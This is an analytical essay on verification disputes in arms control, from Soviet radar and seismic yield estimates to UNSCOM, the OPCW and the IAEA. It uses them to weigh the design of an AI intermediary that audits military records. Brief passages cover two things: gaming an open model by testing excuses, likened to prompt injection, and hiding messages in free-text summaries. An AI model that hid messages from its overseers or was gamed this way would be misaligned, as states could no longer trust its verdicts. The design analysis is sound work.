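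In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country, but made an exception for radars that track objects in space. Soviet officials said this was a space-tracking radar, but American officials replied that it looked almost identical to known Soviet early-warning radars.

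The two governments agreed on the radar's location and size but disagreed about its purpose, which no photograph could prove. The treaty offered no technical test for telling the two kinds of radar apart. The Soviet Union in turn accused the United States of breaking the treaty by modernising its own radars in Greenland and England.

In September 1987 Soviet officials let a group of American congressmen tour the unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the next month they halted construction. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He admitted this because Soviet policy had changed under Gorbachev, not because anyone had found new evidence.

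The commission worked when the accused government was willing to explain itself or quietly change what it was doing, but it could not resolve a dispute when that government flatly denied the accusation. Clearer drafting would have helped more than better cameras, because the exception depended on the radar's purpose. A delegation agreement that let software fire without approval "in self-defence" would have the same flaw. An intermediary could establish from the records that a missile battery had fired by itself, but the two states could argue for years about whether it had done so in self-defence.

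### One magnitude, two yields

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both governments said they would respect the limit from 1976, although neither ratified the treaty until 1990. From 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit. The Soviet Union denied this.

Seismologists abroad could measure the magnitude of a Soviet test, but they had to convert it into a yield. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives one formula for hard rock at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and another for the American site in Nevada. Both formulas relate magnitude to the base-10 logarithm of the yield in kilotons.

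- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y
- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Suppose a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.1. By the Semipalatinsk formula, log Y is (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75, or 2.2, which gives a yield of about 158 kilotons. By the Nevada formula, log Y is (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81, or 2.69, which gives about 490 kilotons. The same recording therefore shows either a test very close to the limit or one more than three times the limit.

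The formulas for estimating a test's yield from its seismic magnitude differ because the hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the old, cold rock beneath Kazakhstan. A legal test of 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk should have a magnitude of about 6.08, which the Nevada formula would convert to 467 kilotons. American government analysts knew they had to correct for the difference but disagreed about how much.

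In 1960, Soviet negotiators reported that a 660-ton chemical explosion had shaken the ground as much as a five-kiloton nuclear test would have in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist, refused to believe it because they had "not given any confirmatory details". Khalturin and colleagues think the Soviet claim makes sense now that seismologists understand how the explosion site differs from Nevada.

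Private scientists began to fill the gap in 1986. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's test site. That summer American seismologists set up instruments in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet site. The seismologists had to switch the instruments off during Soviet nuclear tests, so they could not measure the disputed explosions directly. But they could record earthquakes and chemical explosions to show how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock.

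In September 1987 the two sides set off three chemical explosions of known size for this purpose. Khalturin and colleagues list two nine-ton charges, with magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, and a 20-ton charge with a magnitude of only 2.7. The larger charge blew out of the ground instead of sending its energy into the rock. The signal therefore depended on how the explosive was placed in the ground, even when its size and location were known.

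The governments followed with the Joint Verification Experiment. In August 1988 the United States exploded a nuclear device in Nevada while Soviet scientists measured it, and in September the Soviet Union did the same for American scientists at Semipalatinsk. Each team could lower a cable into a hole near the device. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the teams calculated the yield from how fast it shortened. This method did not depend on rock thousands of kilometres away, so the teams could use its result to check the seismic formula.

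Yield estimates remained somewhat uncertain, even within the Soviet site. Ringdal (1989) compared seismic estimates with yields that Soviet scientists had published. Two explosions in different parts of the Shagan River area, where the largest tests took place, differed in magnitude by 0.13 in a way that their yields did not explain. That difference would change the yield estimated with the Semipalatinsk formula by about half. A government could not safely accuse the other of exceeding the limit by a few tens of kilotons on the basis of one test.

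Many tests together gave clearer evidence than any single test. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) studied all 96 events reported at Shagan River between 1965 and 1988, using two other measures of size alongside the usual magnitude. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded in 1988 that the overall pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons. Averaging over many tests reduces random errors but does not correct a wrong formula for converting magnitude to yield, so the calibration mattered more than the number of tests.

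The 1974 treaty provided for calibration. Each side was to tell the other about the geology of its test sites and the yields of some past tests, but only on ratification. Because the treaty remained unratified, the two governments spent the 1980s arguing about how to convert seismic readings into yields, even though they had already agreed on a way to settle the question. A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests on site. It took effect that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

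The equivalent for a delegation agreement would be for both states to mark a set of invented records by hand before the intermediary judges any real ones. The states would disagree about some of the records, but neither would yet know which answer helped its own case.

### A very small event near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the United States had never before directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. China called the charge groundless and said Washington wanted a pretext to resume its own tests.

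The CTBTO answered the same day. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more and had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. Five days later, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this as full proof that the accusation was baseless, according to *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The finding did not prove this, because the network might have missed a test below 500 tonnes.

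On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Universal Time, and that there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he would not say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings.

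The CTBTO then said in a second statement that its network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organisation could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

The CTBTO's two statements don't contradict each other, but the first was easy to misread as claiming that the instruments had recorded nothing at all. Rodgers and Bermudez quoted that statement in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* to support their finding that public databases showed no seismic event at the test site. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why the CTBTO had waited eleven days to mention the two events. If the CTBTO had said in its first statement that its network could not judge anything so small, China would have had less to quote.

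Seismologists outside the two governments were cautious. NORSAR also found a small signal, with the strong P-waves and weak S-waves that suggest an explosion. But an earthquake can look the same, especially when analysts have only one good station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

Two jolts close together can be an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity it made, or they can be two earthquakes, as Stone (2026) points out in *Can it Be An Earthquake?*. The coordinates in the CTBTO's statement put the two events about 59 kilometres apart, too far for the second to be the collapse of a cavity made by the first. According to Osugi, they also lie well over 100 kilometres from the test site. But the signal was so weak that these positions may be badly wrong, and NORSAR warned that it could not locate its event precisely.

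Mining is another possibility. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, the seismologist Kitov (2026) reprocessed the network's data with a method that looks for signals resembling those of past events. He found 30 candidate events in the wider region over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during the day in places with a history of activity, and Kitov thinks the majority came from mines and other industry. No analyst has reviewed the list, so it is better evidence of how much usually goes unnoticed in the region than of what caused the event at 9:18.

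Khalturin and colleagues found that mining explosions usually register 1.5 to 2 magnitudes lower than a well-buried single charge of the same size, because miners fire many small charges one after another. Their formulas imply that a mine blast would need roughly 300 to 1,400 tonnes of explosive to register magnitude 2.75. Blasts that big are common in industrial countries, but one in the desert near Lop Nur would probably leave a visible pit.

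Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite photographs of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from March 2020 and from June 2020, three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, but acknowledge that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no mark on the surface.

Past error is another reason for caution. In 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). Larger events are easier to identify. For example, *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of past Chinese tests.

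### What a hidden cavity does to the estimate

DiNanno said that China had hidden the test by "decoupling", which means exploding the device in a large underground cavity. Much of the energy then goes into heating and compressing the air, so the surrounding rock shakes less and the usual formulas for estimating yield from seismic magnitude no longer apply. For this reason, *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (Peacock, 2026) leaves out explosions in cavities when deriving its formula.

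Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated the signal corresponded to an ordinary buried explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes. To correct for a cavity, an analyst multiplies this apparent yield by a decoupling factor. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which gave factors of 20 to 40 for cavities in rock and up to 70 for salt. Kitov gives a factor of 5 to 10 for tunnels, based on Soviet experiments with chemical explosives.

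| Assumption | Decoupling factor | Possible yield |
|---|---|---|
| Natural earthquake | – | None |
| Explosion packed tightly in rock | 1 | 3–15 tonnes |
| Explosion in a tunnel | 5–10 | 15–150 tonnes |
| Explosion in a large cavity in rock | 20–40 | 60–600 tonnes |
| Explosion in a large cavity in salt | Up to 70 | Up to 1,050 tonnes |

The highest yield in the table is 350 times the lowest, although every row starts from the same signal. Choosing between the rows requires knowing whether there was a cavity, how big it was and what surrounded it. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it lies in a dried-up salt lake. But Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock, which makes the lower factors more likely.

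A cavity large enough to hide a one-kiloton explosion would have a radius of about 20 metres, according to Kitov. Whoever dug it would have to remove about 33,500 cubic metres of rock, enough to fill 13 Olympic swimming pools, without attracting attention. Radioactive gas might also seep out through cracks. No government has announced finding any, but that is only weak evidence against an explosion this small if it was well sealed.

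The decoupling claim also makes the accusation harder to disprove. A strong signal would indicate a test, and if a weak one is taken to indicate a hidden test, seismic evidence can hardly count in China's favour. The American claim could still be true, but it needs evidence of a cavity other than the weak signal. According to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, the State Department's routine compliance report of April 2025 had not mentioned such testing in China. Washington may have secret intelligence or a better analysis, but other governments can't assess it unless Washington shares it.

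The United States has since tried to improve the method. In the autumn of 2026 it set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). The results may help with future cases, but China had no part in agreeing on the method and could reasonably question how well an American tunnel represents a Chinese one.

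"Undetermined" is the right description of the event, given the public evidence. The CTBTO gave its measurements in its second statement and left governments to decide what the event was. Yeaw presented a measurement together with a conclusion, and others could check only the measurement.

Data from stations inside China might narrow the possibilities. Hansen and Ringdal (1989) used recordings from a station at Urumqi to study Soviet explosions 960 kilometres away, and Lop Nur is much closer to the station than that. But PISM notes that the State Department accused China in a 2020 report of blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. If the treaty were in force, the United States could also ask for an inspection of the site.

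As an alternative, Rodgers and Bermudez suggest permitting very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, and monitoring them openly. This would move the legal limit closer to what the instruments can detect, as the missile treaties did by counting silos instead of warheads. It would also give up part of the ban, and decoupling could still make a forbidden explosion look like a permitted one.

### Why most of an intermediary's alarms could be false

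An AI intermediary might also raise alarms that nobody else could check. In *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, Dengler (2026) guesses that machine learning is one reason the 2020 event drew renewed attention. She offers no evidence for this, but if she is right, the dispute would be harder to settle, because China could not evaluate a model's finding without testing the model.

Even an accurate model can produce mostly false accusations when violations are rare. Suppose State A's forces create 10,000 records a week and one of them shows a real violation. The model catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other records. In an average week it raises 0.9 true flags and about ten false ones, so only about 8 per cent of its flags are true.

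These error rates would make the weekly YES or NO described earlier useless. An honest state with 10,000 records would have no false flags in only about one week out of 22,000, so State B would receive NO almost every week, whatever State A did.

Giving the model less to judge greatly reduces false flags. In the earlier example, it judged only 12 of 412 decisions. At the same rate, it would judge about 290 of the 10,000 records and raise 0.3 false flags a week. If the real violation is among those 290, about three-quarters of the flags would be true. An honest state would still get a false NO in about 13 weeks a year.

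The chance that a flag is right also depends on how often State A cheats, which the two states disagree about. If State B believes there is one violation a week, it should give a flag about a 75 per cent chance of being right. If the true rate is one violation a year, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Two governments could therefore accept the same model and error rates and still draw opposite conclusions from the same flag. For this reason, the box should report its tested error rates with its answer and leave the conclusion to the states.

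### How an accused state would appeal

The appeals procedure outlined for the auditor in a box is based on the reasoning that if a flag is wrong, there must be evidence that shows why, and only an innocent party can produce it.

The accused party has a fixed time to respond to a flag. It can submit more evidence or propose a different question whose answer would clear it. The model judges the appeal inside the box, using instructions that both sides signed beforehand. This prevents the accused from using the appeal to leak data and the accuser from using it to widen the investigation.

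A dishonest party might keep changing its story until the model accepted one. The developers therefore propose a public record, which nobody can erase, of every appeal, whether accepted or rejected, and every query the box refused. When an appeal succeeded, a model inside the box would add a few words about what changed, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Repeated failed appeals would suggest that a party was trying different stories, because an honest party would make only occasional corrections, which would succeed at the first attempt.

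The developers believe that this would resolve nearly any dispute and that the model could then be more suspicious. That may be reasonable for a company whose customer can produce a missing email, but a military command might not have the missing evidence or might be unwilling to admit it exists.

### Could it appeal without revealing secrets?

Suppose the box flags the strike in the earlier example, which a commander approved by telephone when the data link failed. State A can send the box an encrypted recording of the call. State B never hears the recording, so this part of the procedure keeps the call secret.

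Written summaries in the public record could reveal secrets. If a summary said "Approval given by backup telephone", State B would learn that its rival's data link fails and that there is another way to authorise a strike. Free text could also carry a hidden message. Six words chosen from a list of a thousand could encode about 60 bits, more than the 52 bits that a year of weekly yes-or-no answers can release. Rivals should drop the summaries and let ordinary code publish only "accepted" or "rejected".

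Even the number and timing of appeals could reveal information, since a burst might mean that a command post was having trouble. The box could therefore hold all results until the end of the month. State B would wait longer for its answer, but that should be tolerable when the records concern exercises.

Proposing a new question is riskier than sending evidence, because State B would want to read the question before agreeing to it. A question such as "Did the deputy at the northern command post approve this by telephone?" reveals most of the answer. The two states could draw up a list of follow-up questions in advance and let State A choose from it privately, but State A could not then use the box to raise an explanation that nobody had foreseen.

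The record of attempts also has a serious weakness if the model is open. State A can test excuses on its own copy, as it could test a prompt injection, and submit only the one that works. The public record would then show a single successful appeal, just as it would for an honest state. Using a secret model for appeals would make this testing harder, but the states would again have to trust its maker.

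State A could also fake the telephone recording after seeing the flag. To prevent this, the agreement could allow only evidence whose digital fingerprint the box had received before the flag. State A would then have to send fingerprints of its telephone recordings, maintenance logs and duty rosters as it created those records, which would cover far more of its records than the decision log alone. The rule still would not catch a call that State A had staged at the time.

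Some honest explanations would be impossible to verify because nobody had kept a record, and the box should then return "undetermined". But if that result had no consequences, a guilty state would aim for it every time. A possible remedy, drawn from the Soviet test yields, is to judge the whole series of cases when single cases are too uncertain.

With the model judging about 290 records a week, an honest state would receive about 15 false flags a year. If it could clear nine out of ten, one or two cases would remain undetermined. A state that broke the rule once a month and could not explain the violations away would have about 12 undetermined cases. If six such cases in a year triggered a meeting, and the cases were independent, an honest state would trigger one about once in 200 years, and the monthly violator would trigger one in 98 years out of 100. A state that cheated only once or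 twice a year would pass unnoticed.

The meeting could be private, like those of the Standing Consultative Commission, so that State A could explain a faulty data link to a few officials without making it public. The commission's record with the silos suggests that private meetings would settle many honest misunderstandings. To deal with a denial like the one over Krasnoyarsk, the agreement would also need a deadline after which State B could send inspectors or suspend its own obligations.

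## What keeps a technical body independent, and how is independence lost?

Appeals and private meetings can settle a dispute only if neither side thinks the verifier works for the other. Technical bodies struggle to keep that confidence because they depend on governments, which pay for them, choose their directors, lend them specialists, pass them intelligence and decide what to do with the results. When member governments' political aims shape any of this, or people believe they have, diplomats call it politicisation.

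### Antennas in the camera relays

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Governments supplied most of UNSCOM's staff and kept paying them, according to Mail & Guardian. UNSCOM's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, came through the British Foreign Office and told Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that governments had provided most of his colleagues too. The deputy head, Charles Duelfer, was on loan from the US State Department, he said in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000).

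Governments lent UNSCOM the missile and nerve agent experts that the UN did not employ itself. These loans also gave intelligence services access to UNSCOM.

UNSCOM's remote monitoring system eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect tapes from the cameras. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas inside. The antennas picked up microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. A relay on the right hilltop could intercept these narrow beams more easily than aircraft or satellites could, but the messages had little to do with banned weapons.

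The operation probably took place. Gellman relied on unnamed officials and documents describing it. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart and should have found anything odd. But the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat their earlier flat denials. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said only that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM.

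UNSCOM's leaders did know about a second operation, in which inspectors used commercial scanners to listen to the Iraqi units hiding weapons. These units were close to Saddam Hussein, so the recordings also interested anyone who wanted to overthrow him. According to Global Policy Forum, the former inspector Scott Ritter said that the United States took over the eavesdropping in April 1998 with the approval of Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) reported that Butler denied his team had helped anyone spy. According to an earlier article by Gellman, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had already seen evidence to the contrary and found it convincing.

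UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back. The spying scandal was only one reason for UNSCOM's collapse, since Iraq had obstructed the inspectors long before the spying became public. But the scandal made it much harder for other governments to dismiss Iraq's complaints.

### What UNMOVIC changed

In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that monitoring be, if anything, more intrusive, but that UN employees carry it out instead of borrowed experts wherever possible. In *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, Springer connects this advice with the reports of spying. That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and Hans Blix became its head.

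The UN recruited and employed UNMOVIC's staff directly. A British minister told Parliament that the commission did not have to inform London when it planned to hire a Briton (Hansard (2002)). Its money came from a small share of Iraq's oil exports, so it did not have to ask governments for contributions. The Mail & Guardian counted 270 staff from 44 countries, including 27 Americans, 25 French and 22 Russians. Only a quarter of them had worked for UNSCOM.

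Blix also changed how the inspectors handled intelligence. In the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating Inspections*, he said that a single specialist would receive whatever governments supplied and assess it critically, since false information was almost as common as true. The supplying government would decide who else could see it. UNMOVIC would give nothing in return, and Blix would dismiss anyone who also worked for another agency. As an exception, he admitted that inspectors would sometimes have to tell a government what they were interested in to get useful intelligence, and that alone could reveal what they suspected.

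UNMOVIC lost some experience in becoming more independent. According to The Washington Institute, some Security Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping veteran inspectors out of the new body. Blix refused to start with a completely new staff, but the pressure shows that governments can also interfere by demanding that a body be independent of someone else. UNMOVIC also still relied on the United States for satellite photographs. Its inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months before the 2003 war, too short a time to judge how well the new rules would have held.

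### Forged letters and the war in Iraq

In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The next month the United States gave the IAEA copies of letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's staff soon found mistakes in them. One letter, dated 2000, bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

On 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that three months of inspections had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began on 20 March. The American-led team that searched Iraq afterwards, by then under the same Charles Duelfer, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and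 not restarted it.

The IAEA was therefore right, and it had stated its findings publicly against the wishes of its largest contributor. Its founders wanted this kind of independence, but it did not prevent the war. Blix, whose own inspectors had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, later told the Arms Control Association that the American military had paid little attention to what UN inspectors had been reporting for years.

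The United States also opposed a third term for ElBaradei. In late 2004 The Washington Post reported that American officials had listened to his telephone calls, looking for material to use against him. Most other governments on the agency's board supported him, and the United States dropped its opposition in 2005.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. Members re-elected him in 2000, a year before his first term ended. Two years later the United States, which paid 22 per cent of the budget, called for his removal. It accused him of mismanagement and of seeking roles the organisation should not have. Bustani said the United States wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspections there would have weakened the case for war.

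On 22 April 2002 the members voted 48 to 7 to remove him, with 43 abstentions. Removal required a two-thirds majority, but abstentions did not count, so the votes of fewer than half of the 98 governments that took part were enough.

Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled that his dismissal was unlawful, because officials can't be independent if governments may end their terms for political reasons. The OPCW had to pay his salary for the rest of his term and 50,000 euros in damages. But by then an Argentine diplomat, Rogelio Pfirter, had been doing the job for a year, and Bustani's successors still knew that a large contributor could have them removed.

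### The inspectors who disagreed about Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus that rebels still held. The United States, Britain and France blamed a Syrian chemical attack and bombed Syrian sites a week later, before the OPCW's team reached the scene. Three powerful members therefore had a strong interest in the inspectors confirming a chemical attack, and Russia, Syria's ally, had the opposite interest.

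The team reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Its mandate did not allow it to name the attacker. Much of the later argument concerned two gas cylinders, one found on a roof and one on a bed. In an internal assessment that leaked in May 2019, Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, concluded that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that rebels had staged the scene.

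A second inspector, the chemist Brendan Whelan, had complained in 2018 that managers rewrote a draft report to make the evidence for chlorine look stronger than it was. He argued that the traces could have come from ordinary sources such as bleach, and said specialists had doubted whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine. He also alleged that American officials had met the team and insisted that Syria was guilty.

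The OPCW replied in February 2020 that Henderson had not belonged to the fact-finding team and that Whelan had left before it did most of its analysis, so neither had seen all the evidence. Independent experts had since studied how the cylinders fell. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, with a mandate to identify attackers, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. It also examined the theory that someone staged the scene and found no good evidence for it.

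The later investigation had more evidence than the two dissenters and tested their explanation directly, so its conclusion is better supported. But the OPCW handled the disagreement badly. If it had published Henderson's calculations alongside its reasons for rejecting them, readers could have compared the two, and the leak would have looked less like the exposure of a secret. Western governments made the same mistake in October 2020, when they blocked Bustani from speaking to the Security Council in support of the inspectors.

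The finding had limited consequences. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia protected Syria from stricter measures in the Security Council (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*).

### Iran, before and after the bombing

Iran is the hardest current case, because two members of the IAEA bombed plants that the agency was inspecting. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain despite years of questions. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

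Nobody has shown that the Board's decision caused the attack, which must have taken far longer than a day to prepare. Grossi, the agency's head, said within days that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. But the timing allowed Iran to describe the finding as an excuse for war.

Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a first bomb, so the stock could supply about ten weapons after further enrichment. It believes that more than 200 kg of the stock is still at one site, but it can't check.

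The loss of continuity of knowledge will matter even if the inspectors return. Suppose they dig out and measure 400 kg of the 440.9 kg. The missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, close to a bomb's worth. Iran could say that the missing material was under the rubble or had burned, and inspectors would have no unbroken record from seals and cameras to check that claim against. The bombing destroyed evidence that would have helped show whether Iran had cheated.

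Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites in 2025, as Grossi told the Board that November (IAEA (2025)). The Board then called on Iran to report on its uranium "without delay", according to Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025). A second war broke out on 28 February 2026, and Arab News reports that it brought new strikes on nuclear facilities. A resolution in June again required Iran to declare its uranium stock and let inspectors verify it. That month, Grossi expected the US-Iranian deal to bring inspectors back, but it did not.

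On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time since 2006. Russia, China and Niger opposed the resolution and eight members abstained. One of the Board's 35 members could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Council put the matter on its agenda the next day by 11 votes to 2, as Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC* reported. China and Russia could not veto that step, but they can veto new sanctions. After the 2006 referral, the Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused.

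The United States, Britain, France and Germany wrote the resolution. Their spokesman said it was needed to show that "safeguards obligations are not optional", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi agrees that Iran is legally obliged to grant access, as he told the Security Council in October (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). The Western governments' best argument is that the war can't excuse Iran's failure to explain the uranium traces, which began before the bombing.

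Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that the attacks had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Iranian officials have also argued that inspection data could guide new attacks.

Given what happened to UNSCOM, it is reasonable to fear that inspectors could help an attacker choose targets. Public evidence doesn't show that they did so in 2025, and the location of Iran's main enrichment plants was already known. But to verify the surviving uranium, inspectors would have to know exactly where it was, which an attacker would also want to know. The agency promises confidentiality, yet journalists quoted its confidential report of 13 November the day it came out. Such reports give totals rather than locations, and inspectors could perhaps weigh the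 uranium at a place Iran chose and publish only the amount. However, an information barrier can hide a measurement more easily than the inspectors' location.

Russia's ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, accused the Western powers of using the IAEA "as a tool to settle scores" with their opponents (TASS's *IAEA new anti-Iranian resolution fraught with new round of escalation*). According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, he told the Board that inspectors had regularly visited the plants before they were bombed and found no undeclared military work there. He also said that Iran cut back its cooperation only because of the attacks. This is a fair reply to the complaint about access, but it leaves out the undeclared sites that led to the original finding.

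China calls the attacks on safeguarded plants the root cause of the breakdown (Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* (2026)). Its envoy to the Security Council said the United States had abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal and used force during negotiations, and should promise not to do so again. In Xinhua's *China calls for political settlement of Iranian nuclear issue* (2026), he accused some members of using the Council for their own political ends. China, Russia and Iran said jointly that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

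By November neither side had moved. The IAEA's report acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, but said the agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Grossi suggested gradual, technical steps. Iran answered that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous three months had been at the Bushehr power plant, which the bombing had not damaged. On 19 November the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Najafi said that this confused cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections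 amid continued military threats* (2026).

This argument is almost entirely about who caused the loss of access and what the Board's members may do with the agency's findings, not about the agency's measurements. Better staff rules could not resolve it, because the agency reports to all its members, and two of them bombed the state it inspects. An AI intermediary would be in the same position if State B responded to a NO by striking State A's command posts. State A would then have little reason to submit records again, even if the NO had been accurate.

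### Split samples and paired inspectors

Some safeguards reduce the need to trust any single person or laboratory. When the OPCW sends a sample away for analysis, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two approved laboratories to test it. If each has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a nerve agent, and their errors are independent, both will do so in one case in 2,500. The laboratories must also pass regular tests, and the OPCW hides control samples of known content among the real ones. A second laboratory doesn't help if somebody tampered with the sample before it was split, so inspectors must also record who has held it since collection.

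Even a control sample can lead to a dispute. In 2018 the OPCW analysed samples from Salisbury in England, where a nerve agent had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW explained that the substance came from a control sample it had prepared itself. The control had worked as intended, but Lavrov could present it as something the OPCW had concealed.

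In 1991, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint nuclear inspectorate known as ABACC. Neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, and both had run secret enrichment programmes under military rule. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and the two countries share the costs and take turns in the senior posts. The IAEA inspects the same plants, often at the same time, but draws its own conclusions.

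ABACC borrows its inspectors from governments, as UNSCOM did, but Argentina and Brazil lend theirs on the same terms and are both inspected. An Argentine inspector who used a visit to spy would invite the same treatment from Brazil. UNSCOM's staff came mainly from countries that Iraq could not inspect in return.

The IAEA's separate check guards against two friendly neighbours agreeing to overlook each other's cheating. The civilian presidents of Argentina and Brazil had been visiting each other's nuclear plants for several years before the two countries created ABACC, so it is not an example of bitter enemies learning to trust each other through inspections.

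### Who would control the machine?

An AI intermediary has no career to protect and no passport, but it would still depend on people who do.

| What an inspectorate gets from governments | What an AI intermediary would need | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A director | Someone to choose and replace the model | Both states sign every change |
| Staff | A company to train the model and engineers to maintain the box | Engineers from each state work in pairs |
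| Money | Funds for hardware, power and testing | Each state pays half, several years in advance |
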